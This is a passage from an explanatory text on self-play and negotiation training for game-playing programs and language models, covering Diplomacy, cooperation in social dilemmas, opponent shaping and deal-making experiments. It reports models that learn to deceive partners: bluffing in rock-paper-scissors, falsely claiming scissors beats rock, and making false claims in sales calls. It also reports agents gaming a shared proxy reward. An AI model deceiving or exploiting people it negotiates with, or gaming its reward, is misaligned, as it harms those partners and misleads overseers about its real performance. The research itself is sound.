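The main test of self-play with mixed motives has been Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. A player who controls 18 of them wins. On each turn, all players write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. Players who never cooperate rarely do well. A unit can support the move of another unit, including another player's, but the support works only if the two orders match exactly.

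In the original game of Diplomacy, players negotiate in private before each turn. Researchers began with the "no-press" version, which has no messages, so players can communicate only through their moves. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA to play this version through self-play, without human games. A player often has more than 10<sup>20</sup> possible combinations of orders, so DORA uses one network to propose promising combinations and another to estimate their value one turn ahead. It then computes an approximate equilibrium among these candidates. As in AlphaGo Zero, the search results become the networks' training targets.

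The researchers first tested this approach on a two-player version, France against Austria, which keeps the same map and rules but is zero-sum. Top players of this version could practise against DORA as often as they liked before the official games. DORA scored 87% over 26 games, or 78% after a statistical adjustment to reduce the effect of chance. However, a program trained specifically to exploit DORA won about 90% of games against it.

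Each game had seven players, so the researchers matched one copy of a program against six copies of another. Equally strong players would each score 14.3%. SearchBot, an earlier program, learned from human games and looked one turn ahead.

| Lone player | Six others | Lone player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another run | 7.5% |
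| DORA from another run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

Six copies of DORA crushed a lone SearchBot, so DORA was not simply a weak player. But it did worse than average among programs that had learned from people, and a program from a second run of the same training did almost as badly among copies of DORA as those programs did. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to the game having many incompatible equilibria. Two allies may do equally well with either one attacking and the other supporting, but they fail if both order the attack.

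The program in the last two rows began with networks trained on human games and improved its value estimates through self-play. It worked best when the researchers kept the human-based proposal network fixed during self-play and stopped training early. Both measures limited how far it could move from human play.

### A penalty for departing from human play

A more direct way to limit this movement is to include it in the objective. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, first train a network to imitate people and call its policy τ the anchor. Their program then looks for the policy π that maximises

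*u*(π) − λ · KL(π, τ)

where *u*(π) is the expected reward and λ sets the strength of the KL penalty for moving away from the anchor. If *Q*(*a*) is the expected reward for action *a* given what the other players do, the solution is

π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) · *e*<sup>*Q*(*a*)/λ</sup>

If two actions earn the same reward, the program chooses between them in the same proportions as people do. It departs from human habits only when doing so earns enough extra reward, and λ determines how much is enough.

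In the demand game, the penalty can change which bargain is stable. Suppose Anna and Ben have settled on 7–3, but people in either seat demand 5 in 90% of games. In the rest, people in Anna's seat demand 7 and people in Ben's demand 3. When Ben demands 3, Anna earns 7 by demanding 7 and 5 by demanding 5, but with the penalty at λ = 2 she demands 7 only 23% of the time. Ben can then expect about 3.8 (5 × 0.77) from demanding 5, which is more than the 3 he is sure to get by demanding 3, so he demands 5 in 93% of games. Demanding 7 then earns Anna almost nothing, and on her next update she does so only 1% of the time. The players have moved from 7–3 to nearly 5–5, the split they would probably have reached with a person.

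The penalty favours what people usually do, whether or not it is fair. If people in Anna's position had usually demanded 7 and people in Ben's had usually accepted 3, it would have favoured that split.

AlphaGo Zero's search also stayed near the network's policy, but that policy changed as the program trained. Jacob and colleagues instead keep their search near a fixed policy learned from human play. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* does the same to keep the final policy close to human conventions.

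In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues found that a moderate penalty improved both playing strength and resemblance to human play. Adding a short search guided by a network that imitates people raised accuracy in predicting the moves of chess players rated around 1900 from 53.2% to 54.3%, and those of professional Go players from 57.8% to 58.5%. With some settings, the network with search also won more than 90% of games against the network alone. This is probably because strong players look ahead too, so a network that only imitates their moves makes mistakes they would not.

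In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) added the penalty to DORA's training loop and called the result Diplodocus. During planning, the program draws λ at random from a range of values to model differences in how closely players follow typical human play, then uses a low λ to choose its own move. It can therefore predict human-like behaviour from others without copying people's mistakes.

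A tournament tested four programs in 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. The organisers paid people by the hour to discourage collusion. The ranks below are among the 43 participants, human and program, who played at least five games.

| Program | How it learned | Average score | Rank by Elo |
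|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger penalty | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker penalty | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Training against imitations of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are 3 or 4 percentage points, so these results don't establish that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much clearer. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program, and a version of it as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

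Diplodocus also had human data, which DORA lacked, so a fairer comparison is with a program that started from the same kind of human imitation but then trained without the penalty. In games among a varied group of programs, that program scored 15%, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%. Without the penalty, programs also became worse at predicting human moves as training went on, even though they had started from human imitation.

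### Cicero and negotiation in words

In the full game, a program must also persuade people. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, which combines a language model with a planner. The language model has 2.7 billion parameters and learned to write messages from 12.9 million examples in about 40,000 human games. The researchers labelled each training message with an "intent", the moves that the sender and recipient would most likely make if the conversation stopped there. The model could then learn to write messages that fitted a given plan for each of the two players.

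The planner predicts everyone's moves from the board and the conversation, then chooses Cicero's own move. When Cicero writes to another player, the planner also chooses a move for that player, picking the one that is best for Cicero among those the player is reasonably likely to make. The language model writes a message based on these two planned moves, and filters reject messages that are nonsensical, inconsistent with the plan or strategically poor. Cicero repeats the planning every time it sends or receives a message.

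Cicero's planner uses policy and value estimates trained through self-play, with a penalty for departing from human behaviour. Cicero learned its wording separately, from human messages, so training for reward did not alter its language. Cicero therefore shows that self-play can improve the plans behind a conversation, but not that it can teach a model to talk. The plans did improve the messages. Experts judged 93% of Cicero's unfiltered messages consistent with its planned moves, against 83% for a version that was given the board state but not the plan.

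Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league in autumn 2022 and sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was more than double the human players' average, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. These scores reflect its tactics as well as its conversation.

Noam Brown, who worked on DORA, Diplodocus and Cicero, gave up the equilibrium approach because of Diplomacy and began modelling the other players instead. He long assumed this required a separate component, but he told Latent Space that he now thinks sufficiently capable language models learn to understand other agents without one. If so, a model's behaviour before any self-play matters a great deal.

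### The social habits of language models

AlphaGo Zero started with random weights, so self-play had no learned behavior to overwrite. A language model begins self-play with tendencies to trust, share or retaliate that it learned from human writing and its developer's later training.

These tendencies vary widely between models. In Affonso's tests, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, while people cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. The models differed much less in games of pure coordination. A model's developer predicted cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did, but cooperation rates also changed between generations. They fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models.

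The last of ten rounds helps show why a player cooperates, because nobody can punish a defection there. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of games up to round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, compared with 10–20% for people typically. Gemini 3 Pro seems to have cooperated for its benefits in later rounds. Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, or it may not have reasoned backwards from the last round. Affonso's tests cannot distinguish these two explanations.

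Cooperation can also depend on wording. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that three larger models cooperated in every round of a prisoner's dilemma when they answered directly, but no longer did so when neutral labels replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". Wording can't explain all of Affonso's results, since those tests used neutral labels throughout. The small Llama-3-8B almost always defected, and when it played one of the larger models, its partner's cooperation collapsed.

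*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found much less cooperation. All six recent models it tested defected in dilemmas played only once, whether or not they reasoned first. Most of Affonso's games lasted several rounds, which gives even a selfish player a reason to cooperate. This explains some of the difference, but not Claude's behaviour in the last round.

A model is not necessarily a good substitute for a human partner in training. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), five small open models played repeated games designed to match human experiments, and none cooperated at the same rate as the human participants.

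### Training for reward erodes cooperation

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether cooperative habits survive self-play. They trained models from several families to maximise their own reward in three games, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the actions renamed A and B.

Another game, Trust-and-Split, requires conversation. Two players divide ten coins. Each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the coins are worth 10 points each to the player with the winning hand and 1 point each to the other. The players exchange one message each and then submit their demands at the same time. If they demand more than ten coins in total, they share the coins in proportion to their demands. Players who tell the truth about their hands and give all the coins to the winner would average 50 points each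 per round, compared with 27.5 if both always demand everything.

Every model family became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models' rewards all started above the reward for mutual defection and drifted down to it, as the calculation with *q* predicts. In Trust-and-Split, the models told each other the truth about their hands and then both demanded all the coins. Honesty did not lower their rewards, because the hands no longer affected anyone's demand.

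Rewarding each player for the sum of both rewards solves this in self-play but leaves the model defenceless against a selfish partner. The researchers therefore adapted a method called advantage alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than expected. Ordinary training makes an action more likely in proportion to the learner's own advantage, *A*₁. Advantage alignment uses this instead:

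*A*₁(*t*) + βγ · *A*₂(*t*) · Σ<sub>*k*<*t*</sub> γ<sup>*t*−*k*</sup> *A*₁(*k*)

Here *A*₂ is the partner's advantage, γ discounts later rewards, β sets the strength of the new term, and the sum measures how well the learner has done recently. Suppose cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the learner and 3 for the partner, and βγ is 1. If the sum is 1, the total is −1 + 3 = 2, and training makes cooperation more likely. If the sum is −1, the total is −1 − 3 = −4, and training makes it less likely. The model learns to help its partner when it has done well recently and to withhold cooperation otherwise.

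The table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split for Qwen-2.5-7B.

| What training rewarded | With its own copy | With a greedy model |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Advantage alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, models trained with advantage alignment earned 2.96 per round with their copies, but only 1.0 when the researchers removed the method's new term. When the researchers froze the trained model and trained a new one to earn as much as possible from it, the new model learned to cooperate. When they repeated the experiment with GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to reason only briefly, the new model instead learned to claim falsely that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B gave up coins as a result.

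Advantage alignment is not yet reliable. Two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play, and when Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on Olmo 3, a model from another family, it ended up producing malformed text in all three runs.

### Learning to influence a learning partner

Advantage alignment is a form of opponent shaping, in which a learner accounts for how its behaviour changes what its partner learns. An early method, LOLA, did this by predicting the partner's next update. Agents trained with it learned tit-for-tat, copying the partner's previous move, but the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it infeasible for language models.

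Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, used a method that needs less computation. They trained two copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, on repeated games. One copy, the ordinary learner, updated its weights after every 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updated only after 100 rounds and was trained to maximise its total payoff over all of them. Its prompt included a running count of past outcomes, so it could learn how its behaviour in one 20-round stretch affected its partner's behaviour in the next.

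| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated just enough early on to keep its partner cooperating, then gradually stopped, leaving the partner with less than it would have got from mutual defection. In the stag hunt, two hunters do best by pursuing a stag together, but either can safely catch a hare alone. Ordinary learners settled on hares in 90% of runs, while the shaper led its partner to the stag every time.

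Shaping gives a learner more influence, and the learner's reward determines how it uses that influence. When Garcia Segura and colleagues altered the shaper's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome, every run ended in cooperation. Rewarding the shaper for the sum of both payoffs worked less well, because at the new equilibrium the shaper cooperated and its partner defected. The experiments used a single small model limited to two actions, so they do not show what happens when a shaper can also make promises or threats.

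### Changing the game instead of the learner

Designers can also change the incentives. Suppose that before playing the prisoner's dilemma, Anna and Ben sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other 3 points. Cooperating now earns Anna 3 whatever Ben does. Defecting earns her 5 − 3 = 2 if he cooperates and 1 if he defects, since the two payments cancel. Her gain from cooperating is

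3 − (2*q* + 1 − *q*) = 2 − *q*

which is always positive. Independent learners would now move towards cooperation, without any special training method.

Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts with repeated play, access to a partner's record, and a mediator to whom players can delegate their decision. Contracts and mediators worked best for capable models. Repeated play was much less effective when partners varied. The researchers also simulated populations in which the more successful models became more common. This selection increased cooperation under these arrangements, whereas it would favour defection in the same dilemmas without them.

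A contract needs someone to check who defected and to enforce the payment. That is easy when the only moves are "cooperate" and "defect", but much harder when the alleged defection is a misleading remark halfway through a negotiation.

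## Negotiation experiments with language models

Researchers can test these arguments in conversation with the game Deal or No Deal, which has an exact score. Two groups, seven years apart, trained programs on the game through self-play and then had them negotiate with people.

### One scenario, worked through

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues studied games in which two players divide a pool of items. In one game, a program and a person had to divide four books, two hats and a ball. The whole pool is always worth 10 points to each player. Every kind of item is worth something to at least one player, and some are worth something to both. The players therefore can't both score 10, but they can gain by trading items they value differently.

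| | Each book | Each hat | The ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the program | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Value to the person | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The program first asked for everything except the ball, which would have given it 10 points and the person 2. The person refused. The program then offered to keep only the hats, and the person accepted, which gave the program 10 points and the person 6. This split is Pareto-optimal, meaning that neither player can score more without the other scoring less. Giving the program one hat and the person everything else, for 5 and 8 points, is also Pareto-optimal. The players can therefore agree that a split should be Pareto-optimal and still disagree about who should get more.

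The four books the program first demanded were worth nothing to it, but giving them up looked like a concession. Lewis and colleagues had not designed this tactic, but they found numerous cases in which their programs demanded a worthless item and later gave it up as a "compromise".

### Self-play in 2017

Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 negotiations between people and trained a small neural network to imitate them. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. They then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the network as it negotiated with another. The trained copy became more likely to use words that had led to above-average scores.

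When both copies learned, their messages drifted away from human language. The researchers therefore froze the partner, so it kept responding as it had learned to from human examples. Inventing a private meaning for a word would bring no reward, because the partner would not learn it. They also made one update on human conversations after every four updates on reward. The trained network still became slightly worse at predicting what people write, though Lewis and colleagues point out that this could reflect a different bargaining strategy rather than worse English.

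The table shows average scores, counting failed negotiations as zero.

| Program | Partner | Program's score | Partner's score | Games with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Frozen network | 5.4 | 5.5 | 87.9% |
| Imitation, then self-play | Frozen network | 7.1 | 4.2 | 89.9% |
| Imitation only | People | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Imitation, then self-play | People | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |

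Self-play raised the program's score by 1.7 points with its training partner, a frozen network, but lowered it by 0.4 with people. Its deals with people were slightly better than before (6.4 points against 6.2), but it made fewer of them. It often repeated the same demand in different words. This worked on the frozen network, but people tended to walk away, even though that left both sides with zero points. The frozen network had learned what people write when they negotiate, but it was a poor predictor of when they give up.

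### Ten rounds with GPT-3.5

Liao and colleagues started with GPT-3.5, which already wrote good English, and gave it only written instructions for the game, without examples of human negotiations. They ran separate experiments with the reward *X* + λ*Y* for λ = 1 (cooperative), λ = 0 (mixed-motive) and λ = −1 (zero-sum).

In each round of training, two copies of the model played 500 games. Each game was recorded from both players' points of view, giving 1,000 records. The researchers kept the records with above-average rewards and fine-tuned the model to reproduce them. They repeated this with the new model for up to ten rounds. Like the policy-gradient stage of the first AlphaGo, this method credits all of a player's choices, good or bad, with the final result. It has no search to find better messages than the model already produces, so it can only make the model's more successful behaviour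 more common.

At the start, two copies of GPT-3.5 reached a valid agreement in 6.8% of games, and the average score in the mixed-motive game was 0.4. Because scores are whole numbers, any record with at least one point was above average. In the first round, the model therefore learned to imitate every negotiation in which it scored any points, at most 68 in all, even if the deal was poor. The filter became stricter as the average rose. At an average of 5.8, a record needed at least 6 points to pass.

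Liao and colleagues then recruited 60 crowdworkers, whose pay depended mainly on the points they scored, and collected 1,175 games between people and models from different rounds.

| Game | Measure | Own copy: before | Own copy: after | People: before | People: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Score | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| Cooperative | Games with a deal | 6.8% | 91.0% | 32.7% | 64.0% |
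| Mixed-motive | Score | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Mixed-motive | Games with a deal | 6.8% | 96.4% | 13.3% | 76.5% |

In the cooperative game, the untrained model did much better with people than with its copy, because people had a reason to help it, for example by telling it which items to propose. People had less reason to help it in the mixed-motive game, and it scored only 0.8.

Self-play produced large gains with human partners in the cooperative and mixed-motive games, where no theorem guarantees any, but it failed in the zero-sum game. These results challenge the simple view that self-play works in zero-sum games and fails in cooperative ones. After self-play, GPT-3.5 also scored more with its own copy than the stronger GPT-4 did without training (8.8 in the cooperative game and 4.3 in the mixed-motive one).

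### Most of the gain came from reaching a deal

In the mixed-motive game with people, deals were almost six times as common after training, but their average value rose only from about 6.0 points to 6.4. These values are the average score divided by the share of games with a deal (0.8 / 0.133 before training and 4.9 / 0.765 afterwards).

Liao and colleagues found the same pattern when they correlated the training round with the model's score. In the mixed-motive games with people, the correlation was 0.29 across all games but −0.04 across only those that ended in a deal. In games between copies that ended in a deal, it was 0.34, so the copies learned to make somewhat better deals with each other, but this improvement did not carry over to people.

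The cooperative game shows a similar gap. After training, the two copies reached a Pareto-optimal result in 89.6% of games, while the model and a person did so in only 38%. Some of the failures were human errors. The model's messages had become much longer, and people did not always read them to the end.

The model mainly learned to follow the rules. It stopped inventing items and learned to submit proposals that matched what it had agreed to. The researchers used GPT-4 to check the conversations, and the share of messages flagged as inconsistent fell from 27% to 6% in the mixed-motive game and from 24% to 4% in the cooperative one. These skills help with any partner because the rules are the same for everyone.

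The results also depend on the starting model. GPT-3.5 already shared a language with its human partners, but it played badly enough to have many easy mistakes to correct. Two open models, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama-2-70B, played even worse and earned points too rarely for the method to start working. More recent models may have little to gain from correcting easy mistakes. In *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark in which students on a course negotiated with language-model agents, about 92% of sessions ended in a deal. The tasks differed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a model that already closes most deals can improve mainly by getting better terms.

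Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may also have been too few for private habits to build up, or that a language model trained on many people's writing may behave more like a varied population than a single player. There were still some signs of overfitting. In the cooperative game, scores with people peaked at 11.6 and began to fall before the tenth round. By the tenth round, only 64% of games with people ended in a deal, and since perfect play averages 15 points, the score was probably below 10.

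In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on mixed-motive games played by GPT-4 before starting self-play. The fine-tuned model's score with people rose from 4.2 to 5.8 in two rounds of self-play, then dropped to 3.6 in the third. Its score with a copy of itself barely changed, from 5.8 to 5.6. Part of the drop may be chance, but the self-play score alone would not have shown it.

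### Why strict competition failed

In the zero-sum game, each player is supposed to write down the items they will take themselves, but the model learned to write down what the other player should get. Suppose two copies of the model agree that, in the earlier scenario, the first takes the two hats and the second takes the four books and the ball. The first copy then writes "four books and a ball", and the second writes "two hats". The proposals still add up to the whole pool, so the game accepts them, and each copy receives what it had promised to the other.

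A human partner writes down their own share as instructed. If that share is the books and the ball, the model's proposal also claims them, nobody claims the hats, and both players score zero. In preliminary tests with people, about 95% of games ended without a deal. Liao and colleagues also ran 100 games between each round's model and GPT-4 and found no real improvement.

They blame the small number of valid agreements, which let a few lucky but odd games dominate the training data. The reward may also have contributed. The table shows what the two copies would earn in the example under each version of the game.

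| Game | Correct proposals | Both inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative (λ = 1) | 16 each | 4 each |
| Mixed-motive (λ = 0) | 10 and 6 | 0 and 4 |
| Zero-sum (λ = −1) | 4 and −4 | −4 and 4 |

Inverting the proposals lowers scores in the cooperative and mixed-motive games, so the filter tends to discard records that contain this mistake. In the zero-sum game, the mistake only changes which copy wins. The filter still keeps the winner's record, which may contain inverted proposals just as easily as correct ones.

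This failure is consistent with the minimax theorem. In the zero-sum version, a player who claims every item cannot lose. Either the proposals clash and both players get 0, or the other player has claimed nothing and the player who claimed everything gets the whole pool. Refusing every deal is therefore a minimax strategy, and two good players have almost nothing to negotiate about. The experiment shows that self-play can produce a private convention even in a zero-sum game, but it is a poor test of whether self-play can teach a model to win contests in language.

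### Learning to beat one partner

A frozen partner is also a fixed target, so the learner may discover that partner's weaknesses instead of learning to negotiate.

*GameTalk* (Conchello Vendrell, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) trained a small Llama 3 model to play three games after or during a conversation with a frozen copy of itself. In one game, a buyer and a seller negotiate the size and price of an order. The trained buyer's share of the available gain rose from 0.38 to 0.82, where 0.5 is an even split. In another, two firms set prices over several rounds, and the model learned to argue for high prices and then undercut its partner.

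The third game, rock-paper-scissors with a chat beforehand, shows most clearly how such gains can depend on the partner. The untrained model won 31% of games, and the best trained version won 73%, typically by hinting at one move and playing another. Against a partner who ignores the chat and chooses at random, every strategy wins one third of games on average, so the 73% depends on a partner that believes the hints. Training also gave the model an extra reward for steering the partner into exploitable choices. Conchello Vendrell and colleagues acknowledge that they used one fixed opponent and did not test the learned strategies on people.

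Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, did test their model with an unfamiliar partner. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to buy products from a frozen seller based on the same model. If the buyer's budget is *B*, the seller's cost is *C* and they agree on a price *P*, the buyer's reward is

*R* = (*B* − *P*) / |*B* − *C*|

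If the budget is $50 and the cost is $30, the buyer earns 0.75 by agreeing to a price of $35. The buyer earns 0 if there is no agreement and −1 for offering more than the budget.

Before training, the buyer usually opened close to its budget. It soon learned to make very low offers, and between roughly the 12th and 20th training steps the seller often refused to deal. The buyer then raised its opening offers a little, and later lowered them again while arguing for longer. With a budget of $56 for one product, the untrained buyer opened at $50 and paid the full $56, while the trained buyer opened at $10 and paid $30.

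The researchers then tested several buyers on 128 new products, with both the training seller and GPT-5.4, which had played no part in training.

| Buyer | Reward with training seller | Deals | Reward with GPT-5.4 as seller | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, untrained | 0.01 | 73.4% | −0.27 | 60.5% |
| Qwen3, trained | 0.77 | 92.0% | 0.41 | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4, untrained | 0.40 | 91.8% | 0.18 | 91.4% |

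The trained buyer's reward fell by almost half with the new seller, GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.4's own reward as a buyer fell by more than half. GPT-5.4 is a tougher seller, which explains the trained buyer's drop without overfitting. The trained buyer earned about twice as much as GPT-5.4 did with either seller, which is good evidence that some of what it learned generalized. However, its share of completed deals fell by 17 percentage points, while GPT-5.4's hardly changed. Lewis and colleagues' program also lost deals when it bargained hard with new partners, who were people. All the sellers in Liu and colleagues' tests were language models, so we do not know how many human sellers would have walked away.

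### Training both sides together

The partner can also keep learning instead of being frozen. *IB-RL* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trained two separate networks, one for each side of a conversation. This is not strictly self-play, since neither network is a copy of the other. Each has its own reward and learns only from the text it generated.

Their method compares several conversations that start from the same scenario. A side's advantage in a conversation is (*R* − μ)/σ, where *R* is its reward in that conversation, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its rewards across the group. For example, rewards of 0, 4, 6 and 6 have a mean of 4, so training makes that side's words less likely in the first conversation and more likely in the last two. Calculating advantages separately for each side prevents one side's success from counting as the other's.

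To keep training stable, the researchers paired the current networks with each other 70% of the time, and otherwise replaced one of them with an earlier version. They also updated the two sides at different rates.

In Deal or No Deal, Wang and colleagues compared co-trained networks with networks that had learned from a fixed partner. All the networks had 9 billion parameters and were tested with the same held-out partner, another language model called GLM-5.2. Each cell below gives the percentage of games that ended in a deal, followed by the average score out of 10, counting failed negotiations as zero.

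| How the policy learned | With training partner | With GLM-5.2 | With DeepSeek V4 Pro | With own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed partner: Qwen-3.5-9B | 89.7 / 6.8 | 79.4 / 2.9 | 59.6 / 1.9 | 56.3 / 3.4 |
| Fixed partner: DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.4 / 5.3 | 88.4 / 5.2 | 86.4 / 5.3 | 46.2 / 3.0 |
| Co-trained, side A | 97.4 / 5.5 | 94.8 / 5.6 | 98.4 / 5.7 | 71.9 / 5.0 |
| Co-trained, side B | 97.4 / 7.9 | 92.9 / 6.3 | 92.7 / 5.7 | 70.6 / 4.9 |

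The co-trained policies reached agreement with both outside models more often than the fixed-partner policies did. With DeepSeek, they reached agreement more often and scored slightly higher than the policy that had trained with DeepSeek did. The differences in agreement rates are statistically significant, but the tests account only for variation between scenarios, so another training run might have produced a larger or smaller difference.

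### Failure with a copy is not failure with strangers

Wang and colleagues argue that policies trained with a fixed partner exploit that partner's habits, citing as evidence the policies' low agreement rates with copies of themselves. The policy trained with DeepSeek had an agreement rate of 86.4% with its training partner and 46.2% with its own copy.

But the same policy reached a deal in 88.4% of games with GLM-5.2, which it had not encountered in training, and its average score was almost the same as with DeepSeek. If it had mainly learned DeepSeek's peculiarities, it should have done worse with GLM-5.2. Wang and colleagues define overfitting as the difference between the reward with the training partner and the average reward with new ones, and by that definition this policy barely overfits.

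The policy trained with Qwen shows the problem much more clearly. Its average score fell from 6.8 with its training partner to 2.9 with GLM-5.2 and 1.9 with DeepSeek. With GLM-5.2, the agreement rate fell by only about 10 percentage points, so most of the loss came from deals on much worse terms. The training partner may have been weak and conceded too easily.

A model can have trouble negotiating with a copy of itself even without overfitting, because two players that both hold out for a good deal can deadlock. Without any training on the game, DeepSeek reached a deal in 75.3% of games with a copy of itself and 84.4% of games with GLM-5.2.

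The co-trained policies also did worse with copies of themselves, at about 71%, than with outside models. In their deals with each other, side A averaged 5.6 points per deal and side B 8.1, an uneven split much like the 7–3 split in the demand game. Each policy had learned one role in this uneven bargain, but both could still negotiate with outside models.

The smaller networks, with 4 billion parameters, fit this pattern less well. The co-trained pair reached agreement in only 51.7% of games with each other, but in 59–72% of games with the two outside models. Co-training therefore does not guarantee high agreement between training partners, and models can work with others without it.

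### Selling cars by telephone

Wang and colleagues' main experiment was a sales task based on real calls in China. A sales agent calls someone who has looked at a car online, hoping to get permission to add them on WeChat, a messaging app. The customer's budget and worries are private. The networks playing the agent and the customer first learned to imitate about 50,000 real calls. They then trained together, with the sales network rewarded mainly for getting the contact and the customer network for behaving realistically. DeepSeek V4 Pro assigned both rewards, so unlike in Deal or No Deal, they depended on a model's judgement.

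In the final test, GPT-5.5 played 500 customers, each of whom received three calls about their purchase. The researchers' headline figure, Success@1, is the share of customers who agreed in at least one of the three calls. The last column below gives the average success rate per call, calculated from the three preceding columns.

| How the 9B sales agent learned | At least one call | At least two | All three | Average per call |
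|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 62.8% | 22.2% | 4.8% | 30% |
| Fixed Qwen customer | 78.8% | 39.6% | 10.4% | 43% |
| Fixed DeepSeek customer | 84.6% | 54.4% | 19.6% | 53% |
| Three fixed customer models | 64.2% | 25.4% | 5.0% | 32% |
| Co-trained customer | 89.6% | 63.2% | 23.8% | 59% |

Co-training helped, although the 59% success rate per call is less impressive than the headline figure. Among the smaller networks, it raised Success@1 from 37.2% for the best fixed-partner agent to 53.4%, but the rate of false claims about the customer's details or the car also rose, from 9.7% to 28.6%. Two people read 200 of the conversations, and each agreed with the recorded outcome in 92% of cases. The tests involved no real customers.

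Training with three different customer models hardly improved on imitation. Wang and colleagues suspect that what the agent learned from one customer interfered with what it learned from the others. Training with varied partners had helped in the cooperative game Overcooked, but this result suggests that mixing several strong models is not enough.

The researchers also tried removing the earlier versions and the different update rates. The sales agent's reward began to collapse after about 25 training steps, and its messages turned into repetitive templates. Because they removed both safeguards together, we cannot tell which one mattered more.

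Giving both sides the same reward had an even worse effect. Success@1 fell from 89.6% to 38.0%, well below the level after imitation alone, and the rate of false claims rose from 8.5% to 23.9%. Wang and colleagues report that the two networks learned behaviors that raised their shared reward without making real sales more likely. In another test, the researchers kept the rewards separate but used one mean and one standard deviation for both sides when calculating advantages. This reduced Success@1 to 78.8% because the two rewards were on different scales.

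Liao and colleagues' model, by contrast, improved greatly with people when both players received the same reward. That reward was the exact value of the items both players received, which the researchers wanted to maximise. In the telesales experiment, the networks shared a score from a model, and they could raise it together by favouring whatever that model scored highly. The drop to 38.0% therefore points to a risk of sharing a proxy reward, and does not show that partners with common interests should always have separate rewards.

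## Lookahead search when the next state is another person's reply

The negotiation models learned mainly from their final scores, whereas AlphaGo Zero also learned from its tree search. That search needs a known next position for every move, few enough moves to compare, and a fairly reliable estimate of who is ahead when a simulation stops.

In conversation, a program can compute the next state exactly only while it is producing its own reply, because each new state is then the text so far plus one more word. After that, the next state depends on the other person's answer, which depends on what they know, believe and want, and they may not have mentioned any of it. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes the user as the "transition function" of the conversation, the part that turns one state into the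 next, whereas in Go the rules determine how each move changes the state.

A program can predict the other person's reply by having a language model play that person, most conveniently a copy of itself. The search then finds the best thing to say to someone who would reply as the program would. Assuming this is usually harmless in Go, where an opponent's mistakes help the program, but in tutoring, a pupil who understands less than expected makes the lesson worse for both sides.

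### A tutor's next question

Suppose a pupil writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, having added the numerators and the denominators. The tutor can explain common denominators straight away, or first ask whether 2/5 is more or less than 1/2 and explain afterwards. The lesson succeeds if the pupil then solves a new sum unaided, and each turn lowers the score by 0.05.

When a copy of the tutor plays the pupil, it already knows how to add fractions, so a reminder is enough. It solves the new sum with probability 0.95 after the explanation, and 0.97 if the question comes first.

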